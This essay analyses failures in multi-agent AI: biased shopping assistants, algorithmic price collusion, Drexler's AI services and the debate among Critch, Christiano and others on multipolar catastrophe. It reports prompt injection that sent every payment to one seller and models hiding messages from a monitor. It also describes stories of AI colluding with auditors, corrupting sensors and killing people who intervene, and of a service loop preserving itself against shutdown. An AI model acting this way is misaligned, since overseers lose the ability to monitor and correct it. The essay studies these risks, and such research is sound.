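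When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome for customers. Customers did worse when searches were more realistic, and worse still when the lists of options were longer. In a market of 100 customers and 300 restaurants, increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred cut customers' total gains by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

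The assistants also strongly tended to accept the first proposal they received, choosing it between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased model, chose the first contractor proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third only 13.3 per cent.

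This could make human oversight much more expensive. Suppose a contractor reads each proposal before it goes out, while two rivals let their software reply at once. Her proposals will usually arrive third, and if the customers' assistants choose at GPT-4.1's rates, she will win about 78 per cent fewer jobs than if her proposals arrived first. She could lose this work even if her proposals were better and cheaper and the customers preferred a contractor who checks, because their assistants have a bias towards earlier proposals that neither she nor her rivals chose.

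Bansal and colleagues expect businesses to respond with a race for speed, but their experiment couldn't show one because its agents did not learn from earlier sales. They attribute customers' losses to the assistants' mistakes, not to misaligned incentives. The experiment used models from 2025 or earlier, and better models may make fewer of these mistakes. When a business put fake awards or hidden instructions in its description, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while GPT-4o sometimes sent every payment to that business.

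Sellers may learn to exploit such biases before developers remove them. *Institutional AI* describes a 2026 study by Affonso of what he calls "vertical tacit collusion", in which a shopping platform and its sellers independently learn complementary strategies that exploit the biases of customers' AI assistants. The customers lose money even though the platform and the sellers never make an agreement.

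Systems can also fail together when they have the same goal. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5 to make driving decisions, one on American rules for giving way to emergency vehicles and the other on Indian rules. The American-trained model moved right and the Indian-trained one moved left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each model followed the rules it was trained on, so testing either one alone would have found nothing wrong.

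### Sorting the failures

Hammond and colleagues sort failures between AI systems by the systems' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, systems with the same goal fail to work together, like the two drivers. In conflict, systems with different goals reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another possible outcome. In collusion, systems cooperate when people want them to compete, as the petrol stations seem to have done.

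The report also lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

- some agents know things that others don't;
- small changes to a network of agents have large effects;
- training or competition selects for undesirable behaviour;
- agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops;
- agents cannot make believable commitments or trust one another;
- a group develops abilities or goals that its members lack;
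- groups of agents create new openings for attack.

Their table of case studies lists the German petrol stations under collusion. It lists the Flash Crash under none of the three failures and marks only two risk factors for it, network effects and destabilising feedback. That is reasonable, because the failures depend on agents' goals and the crash can be explained largely without those goals. A trader with a quite different reason to sell could have used the same program, with the same effect on the market.

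The risk that a group of AI systems develops its own abilities or goals is closest to Drexler's proposal for AI services, which Hammond and colleagues cite when discussing it. One service might plan research, another predict the properties of molecules and a third work out how to make them. Together they could design dangerous chemicals, although none could do so alone. Hammond and colleagues also imagine moderation programs on a social network that gradually shift users' political views, although each program only filters posts or increases engagement. They call this part of their report speculative, and as of February 2025 they knew of no group of advanced AI systems whose collective agency posed an obvious risk.

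In section 11.7, Drexler accepts that stable, optimised components could behave unexpectedly when combined, but he expects developers to notice and avoid the designs that cause this. He thinks this should be easier than confining a self-modifying agent that might work against them. He is probably right about a system with one developer, but the booksellers' loop had two, and neither could see the whole design.

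### Drexler's case for checks between services

Drexler also argues that services can check one another. Engineers already compare rival proposals, send designs out for independent review and employ people to attack them, he notes in section 12.8, and separate services could do the same work at a superhuman level. This depends on the services being independent. He contrasts them with classic AGI agents, which some writers expect to share so much knowledge and so many objectives that they would be effectively equivalent.

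A checking service would easily have caught the textbook price. It could have compared each new price with that of a used copy and alerted the seller long before the price reached a million dollars. A reviewer of the trader's selling program might also have asked for a price floor. The petrol stations are a harder case, because a checking service looks for what its client asks it to find. If a station's owner asks it to find pricing mistakes, it won't flag the high prices, because they are profitable for the owner. Drivers or a competition authority would have to commission a different check, and they might not be able to get the stations' data.

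In Section 20, Drexler responds to the worry that checking systems might collude with the systems they check. He considers superintelligent question-answering systems, some of which propose answers while others criticise those answers. He lists conditions that help participants collude and argues that a designer can readily avoid them. The table compares his design with two neighbouring petrol stations.

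| What helps collusion | Drexler's question-answering systems | Two petrol stations |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many proposers and critics | Only two sellers |
| Collusion that works even if some refuse | One critic can expose a false answer | One station can spoil it by undercutting |
| Similar participants | Different histories, roles and objectives | Same product and aim, perhaps the same software |
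| Repeated decisions that everyone can see | Separate decisions, mostly hidden | Frequent price changes on public signs |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Each system gets only what its task requires | Both owners know the local market |

Drexler's designer can choose everything in the middle column, but nobody designs the local petrol market this way, and the station owners profit from most of what is in the right-hand column. His argument that collusion is fragile and easy to disrupt is therefore persuasive for a laboratory that builds its own panel of critics, but much less so for a market. His list still suggests which markets to worry about, and the German results fit it.

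In a 2024 experiment described by Hammond and colleagues, Motwani and colleagues tested whether AI systems can communicate secretly under supervision. They told one language model to hide a message for another in innocent-looking text, while an equally capable model monitored the exchange. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 18 per cent, while GPT-2 showed no ability to do it. Success rates rose significantly when the two communicating models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked.

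This supports Drexler's view that similarity and shared knowledge make collusion easier. The more capable models were better at colluding, which is less encouraging, though they were following instructions and had not decided to deceive anyone. Real diversity may also be hard to get. Hammond and colleagues warn that a handful of leading models could make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. A laboratory that hires ten checking services might then find that all ten rely on the same model and share its blind spots. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) examines how collusion works in markets where sellers use different language models.

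### What kept the damage small

The booksellers and the traders did limited damage, in part because people could interrupt the systems easily and with little harm. Profnath could cut its price without asking anyone, and bordeebook's rule would then lower its own price. The futures exchange could stop trading for five seconds because hardly anyone needs to buy an E-Mini contract that quickly. Most of the affected shares soon recovered. No system in either case acted to prevent the interruption. The selling program could not resist the pause, and resisting would not have served any objective it had.

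The booksellers' spiral and the Flash Crash support an early part of Critch's argument, that systems with modest tasks can together produce something that none of their owners wanted or could predict from their own system alone. The two cases don't make the last steps of his Production Web more likely. Those steps also require that the companies' facilities be well defended and that people depend on them for basic needs, so that stopping the process could be as dangerous as letting it continue.

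The Flash Crash also shows how little time people may have to react. At 2:45:28, a safeguard stopped trading automatically, without anyone at the exchange deciding to stop it. The safeguard worked because people had installed it in advance, which they could do because a sudden fall in price is easy to measure. Regulators later had exchanges apply a similar rule to individual shares.

The petrol stations' prices never spiked, so a safeguard that looked for sudden changes would have found none. Drivers who paid too much are unlikely to get their money back. The pricing software doesn't resist being switched off, but the owners who can switch it off are earning more because of it. If one owner switched hers off and charged less, she would give up some profit, and her neighbour's software might match her price the same day.

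## Whether aligned systems can still fail together

The petrol stations' software made drivers pay more, but it served the stations' owners well. In Critch's Production Web, however, the companies use up the water and oxygen that their own shareholders need, which suggests that the companies' AI was not doing what its owners wanted. If so, the story describes ordinary misalignment, which competition only made worse.

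### Why the shareholders lose

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the discussion below Critch's post that the management assistants and DAOs fail because they aren't aligned with the goals of their own users and owners. She therefore didn't see why the stories called for a new kind of technical research. She agreed that a world with many AI systems could have its own problems. For example, systems aligned with different people might interact in a way that leaves all those people worse off than necessary. But she couldn't find that problem in Critch's stories.

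Christiano asked at what point a company would stop being able to pay its shareholders if every machine in it were trying to benefit them. He argued that a company with aligned AI would also automate everything, join the web of trades and produce about as efficiently as possible. Competition would force it to produce and reinvest, but the eventual proceeds could still go to its shareholders. Companies that produce a lot will succeed whether they value production for its own sake or as a means to something else. He also thought that if food and oxygen ran short, aligned AI would work as hard to secure them as the machines in the story work to build factories.

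As part of the same argument, he asks why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't warn its board. Aligned systems want their owners to do well, so they too would see the outcome as a catastrophe and would have good reason to ask people to help avoid it.

One commenter doubted that companies aim to benefit their shareholders even now. Companies usually try to raise the value of their shares, which is not the same thing. Suppose a shareholder lives downstream of the company's factory, and dumping waste in the river adds $500 to the value of her shares but ruins her drinking water. An AI that faithfully pursued the company's official goal would dump the waste. Christiano would presumably call this AI misaligned with her, and he would be right, but it might be doing exactly what the company's managers ordered.

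### A game between two faithful systems

Critch replied that his stories describe a bargaining failure, in which every party would prefer another available outcome but they fail to agree to switch to it. He had thought this was obvious, but conceded that he should have said it at more points in the stories. A simple game shows how this can happen without any misalignment.

Two chemical companies each have one owner and one AI, which does exactly what the owner would want if she knew everything the AI knows. Each AI chooses whether to keep or drop the safeguards that limit pollution. If both companies keep them, each earns $10 million a year. A company that drops its safeguards can charge less and takes $4 million of profit from its rival. If both drop them, these gains cancel out. Both owners live nearby, so each company that drops its safeguards does $3 million of harm to each owner. The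 table gives the results in millions of dollars, with the owner of company A first.

| | B keeps its safeguards | B drops its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its safeguards** | 10, 10 | 3, 11 |
| **A drops its safeguards** | 11, 3 | 4, 4 |

If B keeps its safeguards, A's owner gets 11 by dropping hers and 10 by keeping them. If B drops its safeguards, she gets 4 by dropping hers and 3 by keeping them. Her AI drops the safeguards because she gets 1 more in either case, and B's AI does the same for its owner. Each owner therefore gets 4, although each would have gotten 10 if both had kept their safeguards.

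Neither AI overlooked the pollution or deceived anyone. Each could have warned its owner how the year would end, and she might still have told it to go ahead, because a warning doesn't change the payoffs. But it gives the owners a reason to look for an agreement that would change them.

However, this game does not as easily explain how humans could go extinct. Let *g* be the profit that a company gains by dropping its safeguards, and *h* the harm that this does to each owner. A faithful AI drops them if *g* is greater than *h*. If dropping them would kill the owner, *h* would be greater than any profit, and the AI would keep them even if its rival did not. Two companies with perfectly aligned AI could ruin a river, but they would not knowingly kill their owners, as long as each company's pollution made a real difference to whether the owners died.

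With more companies, each one makes less difference. Suppose *N* companies would together do harm *H* to every owner if they all dropped their safeguards, and each is responsible for an equal part. Each AI then drops the safeguards if *H*/*N* is less than *g*, or in other words if:

*N* > *H*/*g*

If each owner values her life at $1 billion and a company gains $4 million by dropping its safeguards, the threshold is 250 companies. With 100 companies, all the AIs keep their safeguards, but with 300 they all drop them and the owners die, even though every AI served its owner perfectly. Critch's claim is therefore much more plausible for a crowded industry than for a contest between a few powers.

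### What an enforceable agreement changes

Now suppose the two owners sign a contract that fines a company $8 million for dropping its safeguards, and inspectors catch a quarter of violations, so the expected fine is $2 million. If the rival keeps its safeguards, dropping them is now worth $9 million and keeping them $10 million. If the rival drops its safeguards, the values are $2 million and $3 million. Each AI therefore keeps its safeguards whatever the rival does, although the AIs and their owners are the same as before. Any expected fine above $1 million would have this effect.

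The companies might not need inspectors if they expect to compete for many years. The petrol stations could keep their prices high because each could respond to a price cut the next day, and a similar threat could protect the safeguards. Suppose each AI will permanently drop its safeguards if the other does. An owner whose AI drops them first then gains $1 million this year but loses $6 million in every later year. She does better by keeping them as long as a dollar of next year's profit is worth at least about 14 cents to her today. But a chemical company may be able to hide changes to its filters, whereas petrol stations display their prices on a sign. Retaliation also comes too late if the harm is irreversible.

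An agreement between the owners protects other people only as a side effect of protecting the owners. If all the harm fell on people who owned neither company, each owner would get 10 whether both companies kept their safeguards or both dropped them, so neither would have a reason to sign. The people harmed, or a government acting for them, would need to take part in the bargain.

A third company that had not signed could also drop its safeguards and take customers from both. Critch mentions antitrust law as another obstacle to agreements between boards. Competition authorities are suspicious when rivals agree to compete less, and could see an agreement to slow down together as a cartel.

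### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch's other main reply was that he and Christiano were using "aligned" differently. Christiano seemed to treat alignment as something a system either has or lacks, while Critch treats it as a matter of degree. He expects researchers to find ways to increase alignment but not to guarantee that it is perfect. He thinks it is very unsafe to treat a number close to 1 as if it were 1, because 0.9999 to the power of a million is about 4 × 10^−44, while 1 to the power of a million is still 1.

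Suppose an AI makes a million decisions, and its owner would endorse each one with probability 0.9999. If the decisions are independent, the chance that she would endorse all of them is 4 × 10^−44. On average, she would object to about 100. These bad decisions would cause a catastrophe if a single one were enough, or if they added up and nobody corrected them. If people found and reversed 99 out of every 100 bad decisions, the chance that none remained would rise to about 37 per cent.

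The result can be very different if the decisions are not independent. If all the bad decisions come from one hidden flaw, and there is a 0.0001 chance that the system has it, the chance of a million good decisions is still 0.9999. The direction of the errors also matters. Random mistakes may largely cancel out, but Critch expects competition to push mistakes towards favouring production over people, and those would add up.

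He considered the objection that an AI that is aligned well enough might correct its own remaining faults. He doubted that many systems would be close enough to perfect alignment for this to work, and he thought that how close a system needed to be would depend on what other parties were bargaining for.

Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he thought Critch's automated chief executive was more than slightly misaligned. It keeps its board content with each decision while drifting further from what the directors really want. He considered an AI that behaves well only when people can check, and knows its other actions will lead to their deaths, a central example of what alignment research is supposed to prevent. He said developers would get such a system if they made no progress on alignment and gave today's machine-learning systems the job.

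He also thought the story conflicted with Critch's earlier view that reliability largely determines when companies deploy a technology. In the Production Web, buyers adopt less reliable systems because they are more capable, and eventually receive no profits. Critch answered that reliability only has to reach a threshold. He expects companies to deploy AI once it is reliable enough to maintain or increase their competitive advantage, a much lower standard than the reliability needed for an economy that keeps humans alive.

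Critch thinks each system in the production web can be aligned well enough with the people who deal with it that they let it continue, even though the web as a whole is misaligned with human culture.

Critch's two replies have different weaknesses. A pure bargaining failure needs no misalignment, but it can't easily lead to extinction unless there are many parties. Gradual misalignment can lead to extinction more easily, but relying on it means conceding part of the objection, since the AI is no longer doing what its owners want. The replies are more convincing together, because the safeguard that each company drops in the two-company game could be the checking that keeps its AI aligned. The bargaining failure would then cause the misalignment, and a board might accept a large risk while thinking it is small.

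One commenter described how two mostly aligned systems could do terrible harm together. In the example, each system gives a weight of 0.9 to human values and 0.1 to controlling resources. If they were trained to respond to each other strategically, they might compete so ruthlessly for resources that they make the Earth uninhabitable.

This is possible, but only with extreme numbers. Suppose human values score 100 if neither system competes and 0 if both do, and a system gains *c* points of control by competing. For both to compete, the first and then the second must each gain more from the extra control than it loses from the harm to humans. Adding these two conditions gives 0.2 × *c* > 90, so *c* must be above 450, which is more than 4.5 times the score of everything humans value. With 100 such systems, *c* would only have to be above 9, so here too, mostly aligned systems are much more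 dangerous when there are many of them.

### Whether AI could arrange the bargain

If the problem is a failure to agree, capable AI might solve it. Kosoy argued that people with aligned AI could have it design the more cooperative AI that Critch wants researchers to work on now. Uncooperative systems would also have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same. She wanted more research on this, but found it plausible that solving single-single alignment would be enough.

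In another commenter's scenario, several automated chief executives independently notice where the acceleration is leading. Each explains the danger to its board and proposes a coordination scheme. They then approach other companies, many of which are already looking for something similar. The commenter asked why fairly well aligned systems wouldn't invent the bargaining methods that Critch wanted people to invest in.

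Critch doubted that being aligned would automatically make a system successful at bargaining with other companies, and Christiano agreed. Critch thinks production is easier to bargain over than the things people care about. He also fears that the parts of a company that are best at making deals will be those that competition has selected for speed and simplicity, and that these parts will be less aligned with human survival than the company originally was. The board may also have cancelled most of its meetings with the chief executive by the time the chief executive has something to report.

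The commenter who gave the example of the two ruthless systems suggested a reason for optimism. If a system planned and bargained by predicting what people would approve of after careful thought, it would choose ruinous competition only if it predicted that people wanted this, and its bargaining should improve along with its other abilities. The commenter added that bad bargainers would probably be bad at acquiring resources. Critch's companies have to be good at making deals about production but bad at making deals about survival, and the commenter thought Critch should say what kind of training would produce this combination.

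The two-company game suggests that making the agreement binding is harder than finding it, since anyone can see from the table that both owners prefer 10 to 4. AI might help with inspections, for example by checking a rival's filters without learning its trade secrets. But a court or government has to be willing to collect the fine, and the companies' negotiators can't guarantee that, however skilled they are.

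### Why governments might act in time

Carl Shulman, who also contributed the argument about racing to colonise the universe, thought governments would be willing. He pointed out that power is highly concentrated. By his figures in 2021, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world economy of more than $130 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

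Shulman assumed only that a leader's own AI would not blatantly lie to her about humanity's coming extermination. Superintelligent advisers would then tell the leaders of the main powers that unregulated AI, or conflict over it, would kill them along with everyone else. Within each country, AI advisers would help officials detect and stop any company that was trying to overthrow the government, or whose products were trying to. Internationally, the parties would be few enough to bargain and powerful enough to make large sacrifices while staying ahead of everyone else. He compared this to avoiding nuclear war, which leaders do out of self-interest, rather than to climate policy, which requires them to act partly for the benefit of strangers.

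Shulman thinks the *N* that matters in the two-company game is small. Three or four governments can make hundreds of companies keep safeguards they might otherwise drop, and each government has a great deal to lose. He concluded that reasonably effective single-single alignment would eliminate most of the risk.

He mentioned two exceptions. The United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks despite good advice, though he thought they probably wouldn't. *N* would also be large again if AI let tiny firms and countries match the capabilities or weapons of the great powers before those powers could prevent it.

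Critch was less confident that the danger would ever be obvious enough to bring leaders together. In his story about cultures A and B, each step away from human values is too subtle to prompt a meeting. An honest adviser could still point out the trend, since its job includes noticing subtle changes. But the forecast might be only a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe within twenty years, and a leader who is worried about a rival may decide to carry on, even if the adviser is aligned and the leader understands its warning.

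### A flash war without bad intentions

Another commenter retold the Flash War to show that aligned advisers might not be enough. In this version, both countries hand most military decisions to AI systems that are mostly aligned but much less competent at making them than the leaders believe. The systems commit to retaliating immediately if attacked. They tell the leaders about these commitments and persuade them, in good faith, that this is the best strategy and won't lead to catastrophe. Something then triggers the commitments. The war moves too fast for the leaders to intervene effectively, or they decide that the AI still offers their best chance, and the fighting continues until humanity is extinct or civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery. At every step, the leaders and the AI do what they think is best for their own side.

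Shulman found it implausible that leaders would need to, or would, irreversibly hand over so much to such incompetent systems. If AI was powerful enough for countries to let it launch nuclear weapons without human direction, he expected it to be reasonably good at forecasting the danger. Bargaining problems could still lead to mutual destruction, but he thought the AI should have given a well-calibrated estimate of that risk, so on average the outcome shouldn't be a surprise.

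The commenter was less sure, because leaders might see AI outperform people at many other tasks and wrongly assume it was also better at this one. Competitive pressure could make them deploy it before testing it properly, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders did judge the AI's competence correctly, that might only be because researchers had spent years building simulations and other tools for testing how AI systems behave in conflicts. Even if a leader could take back control during the war, she might not want to, in case a pause put her side at a decisive disadvantage.

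Shulman's reply works better against a system that is bad at everything than against one with a particular weakness. An AI can be very good at predicting how a missile will fly but bad at predicting how a frightened government will react to it, because governments have many missile tests to learn from but no nuclear wars between AI systems. Still, the commenter's story depends on incompetence, so it doesn't show that systems that are both aligned and competent would fail.

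### The same disaster told as misalignment

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he had written a few months earlier. Critch's post reminded him to share it. The story is deliberately gloomy. It assumes that alignment is harder and the outcome worse than he expects, but also that society handles AI more competently.

The story begins with a boom in which AI runs factories, writes code, designs drones and chooses investments. Before long, people can't judge its designs or arguments, so they judge it by results. Amazon pays its shareholders, the numbers in people's accounts go up, and American cities stay safe in elaborate war games.

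Some of these results turn out to be false. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages from it make everything look fine. People respond by penalising the AI for any fraud they discover later and by adding more cameras, audits and other checks. The AI learns to avoid anything that people will eventually notice.

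This works for a while, and life improves. But machines gradually take over building the sensors, running the audits and enforcing the regulations. People also train watchdog systems to warn them of danger. Those trained to be sceptical always report a problem they can't demonstrate, and those trained differently always report that there is none. Eventually machines disable the sensors, seize the data centres and make the records show only good news from then on. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

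| | Production Web | Christiano's story |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI pursues | Opaque objectives that favour production | Results that people will judge to be good afterwards |
| Why nobody stops | Companies that automate less fall behind | A country that stopped alone would become militarily irrelevant |
| What people notice | Cheap goods and an economy they can't audit | Better homes and health, and no reports of trouble |
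| How control ends | People depend on well-defended facilities and can't shut them down | Machines corrupt the sensors and overpower people |

Competition matters in both stories. For quite a long time in Christiano's story, people understand the economy well enough to shut it down, but they don't dare do this unless China does too. They also strongly prefer regulations that don't make their country less competitive. Yet he considers every machine in the story misaligned. The Ponzi scheme's AI can predict that its client will object, and the machines that build sensor networks deliberately leave weaknesses in them. No machine in the story tries to help people but fails because of how it interacts with the others.

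One commenter used the two stories to identify a disagreement about monitoring. In the commenter's view, Critch's approach is useful if people can stay safe through constant vigilance, with good institutions, less competitive pressure and AI that pursues its imperfect goals honestly. Christiano's story is a counterexample, because people in it try something like this and it works only for a time. The commenter suggested that Christiano thinks it is nearly always easier to fix the misalignment itself.

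In Christiano's story, the economy goes from seeming a little strange to changing beyond recognition in about three years, which he considers somewhat fast. He would find the story significantly less frightening if the change took much longer, because people would have more time to solve the problems.

Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, found both stories plausible and quite similar. Critch tells his mainly as a failure of coordination, and Christiano tells his as a failure of alignment. Shah thought that both failures made each story much more plausible, and that eliminating either one, or making it significantly less bad, would make the story no longer seem very plausible. Critch agreed.

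Both sides have made a substantial concession. If Critch accepts that good enough alignment would prevent the Production Web, his remaining claim is that competition will stop companies from achieving that level of alignment. And if poor coordination is part of what makes Christiano's story plausible, alignment research is not the only way to prevent the outcome he describes.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* quotes a case described by Katja Grace that also depends on two failures. A man called Bob gets a great business and a misaligned AI gets the future, which suits both of them but is worse for everyone else. This happens only because Bob is willing to misuse the AI and the AI has values of its own. Better alignment or a law that prevented Bob from making the decision would have stopped it.

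The remaining disagreement was mostly about which research to do. Critch thought large technology companies would keep trying to make AI do what they wanted, so a new researcher could contribute more by working on how companies and countries can cooperate. Christiano replied that the companies in Critch's story already try this and fail. He valued better coordination too, but expected more from studying how existing people and institutions cooperate than from multi-agent reinforcement learning. Shah thought alignment was a slightly better choice for technical researchers, but that a person's own interests mattered more.

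### The argument in 2025

The dispute returned in January 2025, when Jan Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that people could lose their influence over society step by step as AI replaces them. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, commented that he still didn't think this kind of failure was plausible if developers could align each AI system with its designers' intentions at little extra cost. He cited Kosoy's and Christiano's objections to Critch. He was more worried that a few people would use aligned AI to seize power.

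Kulveit replied that Greenblatt was assuming more individual control than people have even today. Chief executives and prime ministers have their own preferences, but they also serve the institutions they lead, for example by making the company grow or keeping the state strong. This argument differs from Critch's point about bargaining. It raises the question of whether an AI aligned with "the company" serves the chief executive as a person or the role she has to play. If it serves the role, Shulman's honest adviser might tell a prime minister how to keep her country ahead and mention the danger to her grandchildren only if she asked.

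### What somebody would have to ask of services

None of these writers considered how the argument would change if bounded services replaced the automated chief executives, so the consequences for Drexler's proposal have to be inferred. Kosoy, Christiano and Shulman rely on AI that notices a danger, mentions it without being asked and helps to negotiate a way out. An automated chief executive with a broad and lasting task might do all of this, but services would do it only if somebody commissioned it. In the chemical company, one service would forecast next quarter's sales and another would find the cheapest ingredients. Neither would report what was going to happen to the river, even if the models behind them could easily predict it.

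People could commission the missing work, because forecasting and negotiation can both be services. An owner could order a report on the pollution both companies will cause over the next ten years, then have another service draft an agreement. The agreement would be worth $6 million a year to her, so she could easily afford $1 million for the report. But she has to suspect a problem before ordering it. An insurer or a ministry could partly solve this by commissioning a yearly report on the combined effects of an industry's services, which no single company would have the data to estimate.

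A forecaster that stops after delivering its report also has no long-term plans that an honest report could disrupt. Christiano's watchdogs had similarly narrow jobs, but they failed because people trained them to produce alarming or reassuring reports and couldn't tell which were true. Dividing the work among services doesn't solve that problem, although several independent forecasters would make false reports easier to spot.

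Negotiation is a harder case for Drexler. Two companies that want to trust each other's safeguards need repeated dealings, visible behaviour and shared information, all of which he would avoid to prevent collusion. The companies could negotiate through separate services with a public mandate and have people sign the result. This would keep their other services apart, but it would take time, and somebody would have to think of it. A board that wants to hear about dangers it hasn't thought of, without having to ask, has a reason to buy a system with a broader task and no end date.

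## Whether competition turns services back into agents

A board that buys such a system has bought a goal-directed agent, even if it only wanted better warnings. Drexler's proposal protects people only while firms keep using services, and competition could end that protection in two ways. Buyers may come to prefer agents, or firms may connect their services so that the combination behaves like an agent, even though nobody asked for one.

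### The economic case for agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, compares agents with "tool AIs", which give people information and leave them to act on it. A navigation app is a tool AI, and a self-driving car is an agent. Gwern expects agents to win in markets and in war because they deliver the result users want. A driver wants to arrive, and good directions are only a substitute. An investor would rather have "a money pump spitting cash at us" than excellent advice about shares.

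People also slow the process down, so a firm can gain by replacing them with AI that is worse in most other respects. If software prepares a deal in a tenth of a day and a manager takes a day to approve it, the firm can complete 11 times as many deals without her. It earns more even if each deal is 90 per cent less profitable.

Gwern's example of this kind of change is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the play to the program and chose among its suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. But chess has a clear winner, and a mistake hurts only the player. People may stay useful for longer in decisions where nobody agrees on what a good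 result is, as Drexler expects of strategic decisions.

Gwern's argument is stronger against tool AIs than against services, because services can act. A firm could stop requiring human approval for its negotiating service's deals and still have a service whose task ends on Friday. But someone then has to commission the next week's task, which also takes time, so Gwern's argument applies to services at that step.

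He also argues that agents will be more intelligent, since they can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think. A clinical trial that can stop once the answer is clear, for example, often needs a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would. An agent can always choose not to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. However, Gwern counts it as agency when a network chooses which words in a sentence to concentrate on. A translation service can do that and still have no objective beyond translating the passage. His argument gives developers a reason to let systems make more choices within a task, but not to give them tasks that never end.

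In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) argues that Drexler's proposal faces a dilemma, because more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo's own comments are an example of work that is hard to divide. While writing them, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how to split this between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. Many tasks also draw on the same abilities, so it may be cheaper to build one system that has them all. Ngo doesn't object to systems with many parts, but he thinks developers will fall behind if people have to specify or understand what each part does.

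Ngo also describes how an open-ended goal could enter a world of services. Once a chief executive can't improve on the strategy that one service suggests or on the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep her. The services merge into one system, and the company may well give it a goal such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats, so the two disagree less than the titles of Drexler's sections suggest. The scenario is also much like the first steps of Critch's Production Web.

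In the discussion of Ngo's comments, one reader expected people to stay involved in nearly all important decisions for a long time. The reader thought a chief executive would only have to check that the AI's plan made sense, as a driver checks that her navigation app isn't sending her down a closed road. Ngo answered that the AI would then be the real chief executive, and the human would be more like a board of directors ready to stop it.

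### Compelling value for whom?

In Section 12 of his report, "AGI agents offer no compelling value", Drexler argues that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and that a pool of services can do all of these. He expects curiosity and old ambitions to encourage people to build agents with aims of their own, but says that military and economic competition "do not in themselves call for such agents".

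He also thinks services are easier to get right, because a developer can test a component alone without wondering whether an agent is behaving well only to pass the test. A service's goal also has to fit only one task, whereas an agent's goal has to motivate all the useful tasks and none of the harmful ones.

The argument is about what agents and services can produce, but a comment on Drexler's 2023 review of his own report pointed out that buyers may compare them differently. An agent that earns money with little or no supervision is worth a great deal to its owner, even if it adds nothing to production. Services can do everything the productive economy needs, but they don't meet the needs of someone who just wants more money.

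Suppose a woman earns $100 an hour by commissioning services and selling the results. Working 2,000 hours a year, she makes $200,000. An agent that looks for its own ways to make money might earn only $20,000 a year, but if it takes ten hours of her time a year, she can run 200 of them and make $4 million. As other people start running similar agents, the returns will fall, perhaps until each agent earns $1,000 a year and she does no better than with services. By then the agents will be everywhere, but if they make their money by reaching bargains a second before somebody else does, the economy will produce no more than before.

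People already seem to be trying this. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026, covered almost a million actions by agents its customers had built. Trading cryptocurrency for profit was among the most autonomous groups of actions, scoring 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk. Claude assigned the scores, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

Military buyers may have a different reason to want agents. Another commenter on the 2023 review argued that a unified agent can observe, decide and act faster than an organisation of services, so countries will want trustworthy agents to guard against hostile ones. Somebody replied that no army would accept a self-modifying weapon, because the weapon it tested would not be the one it later used. The commenter answered that the advantage comes from keeping the whole situation in view and deciding quickly,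 which a system can do without modifying itself.

That answer also reveals a gap in section 12, where Drexler argues mainly against agents that modify themselves. He is persuasive that few customers need such agents, but the automated companies in the Production Web need only systems that pursue a goal for a long time, and a system with fixed parameters can do that.

### An agent made of services

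Drexler could be right about what buyers want and the danger could still return. Suppose a firm connects its purchasing services as follows:

1. On Monday, a planning service reads the accounts and a file of earlier plans, and writes a plan for the week.
2. A purchasing service uses the plan to draw up a shortlist of suppliers.
3. A negotiating service bargains with them until Friday.
4. An accounting service calculates the week's profit and records it in the file, next to the plan.
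5. A scheduling program starts a new planning service and tells it to build on the plans that earned the most.

Each service has a limited task, a budget and a deadline. But the loop chooses actions over an open-ended period to increase profit, so it fits the definition of a goal-directed agent. If a supplier goes bankrupt, next week's plan will include a new one, and if an engineer replaces the negotiating service, the loop will keep pursuing profit. The goal lies in the scheduler's instruction, the file and the repeated restarts, so an inspector who examined the services one at a time wouldn't find it.

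The loop could even acquire self-preservation, one of Bostrom's convergent subgoals. Suppose computer failures stop the loop for two weeks a year, and each week stopped costs the firm $50,000. One week's plan includes a backup in another data centre for $10,000 a year. This saves the firm a net $90,000 a year, so later plans keep the backup. None of the services has any reason to preserve itself, but the loop will now keep running if somebody switches off the first data centre.

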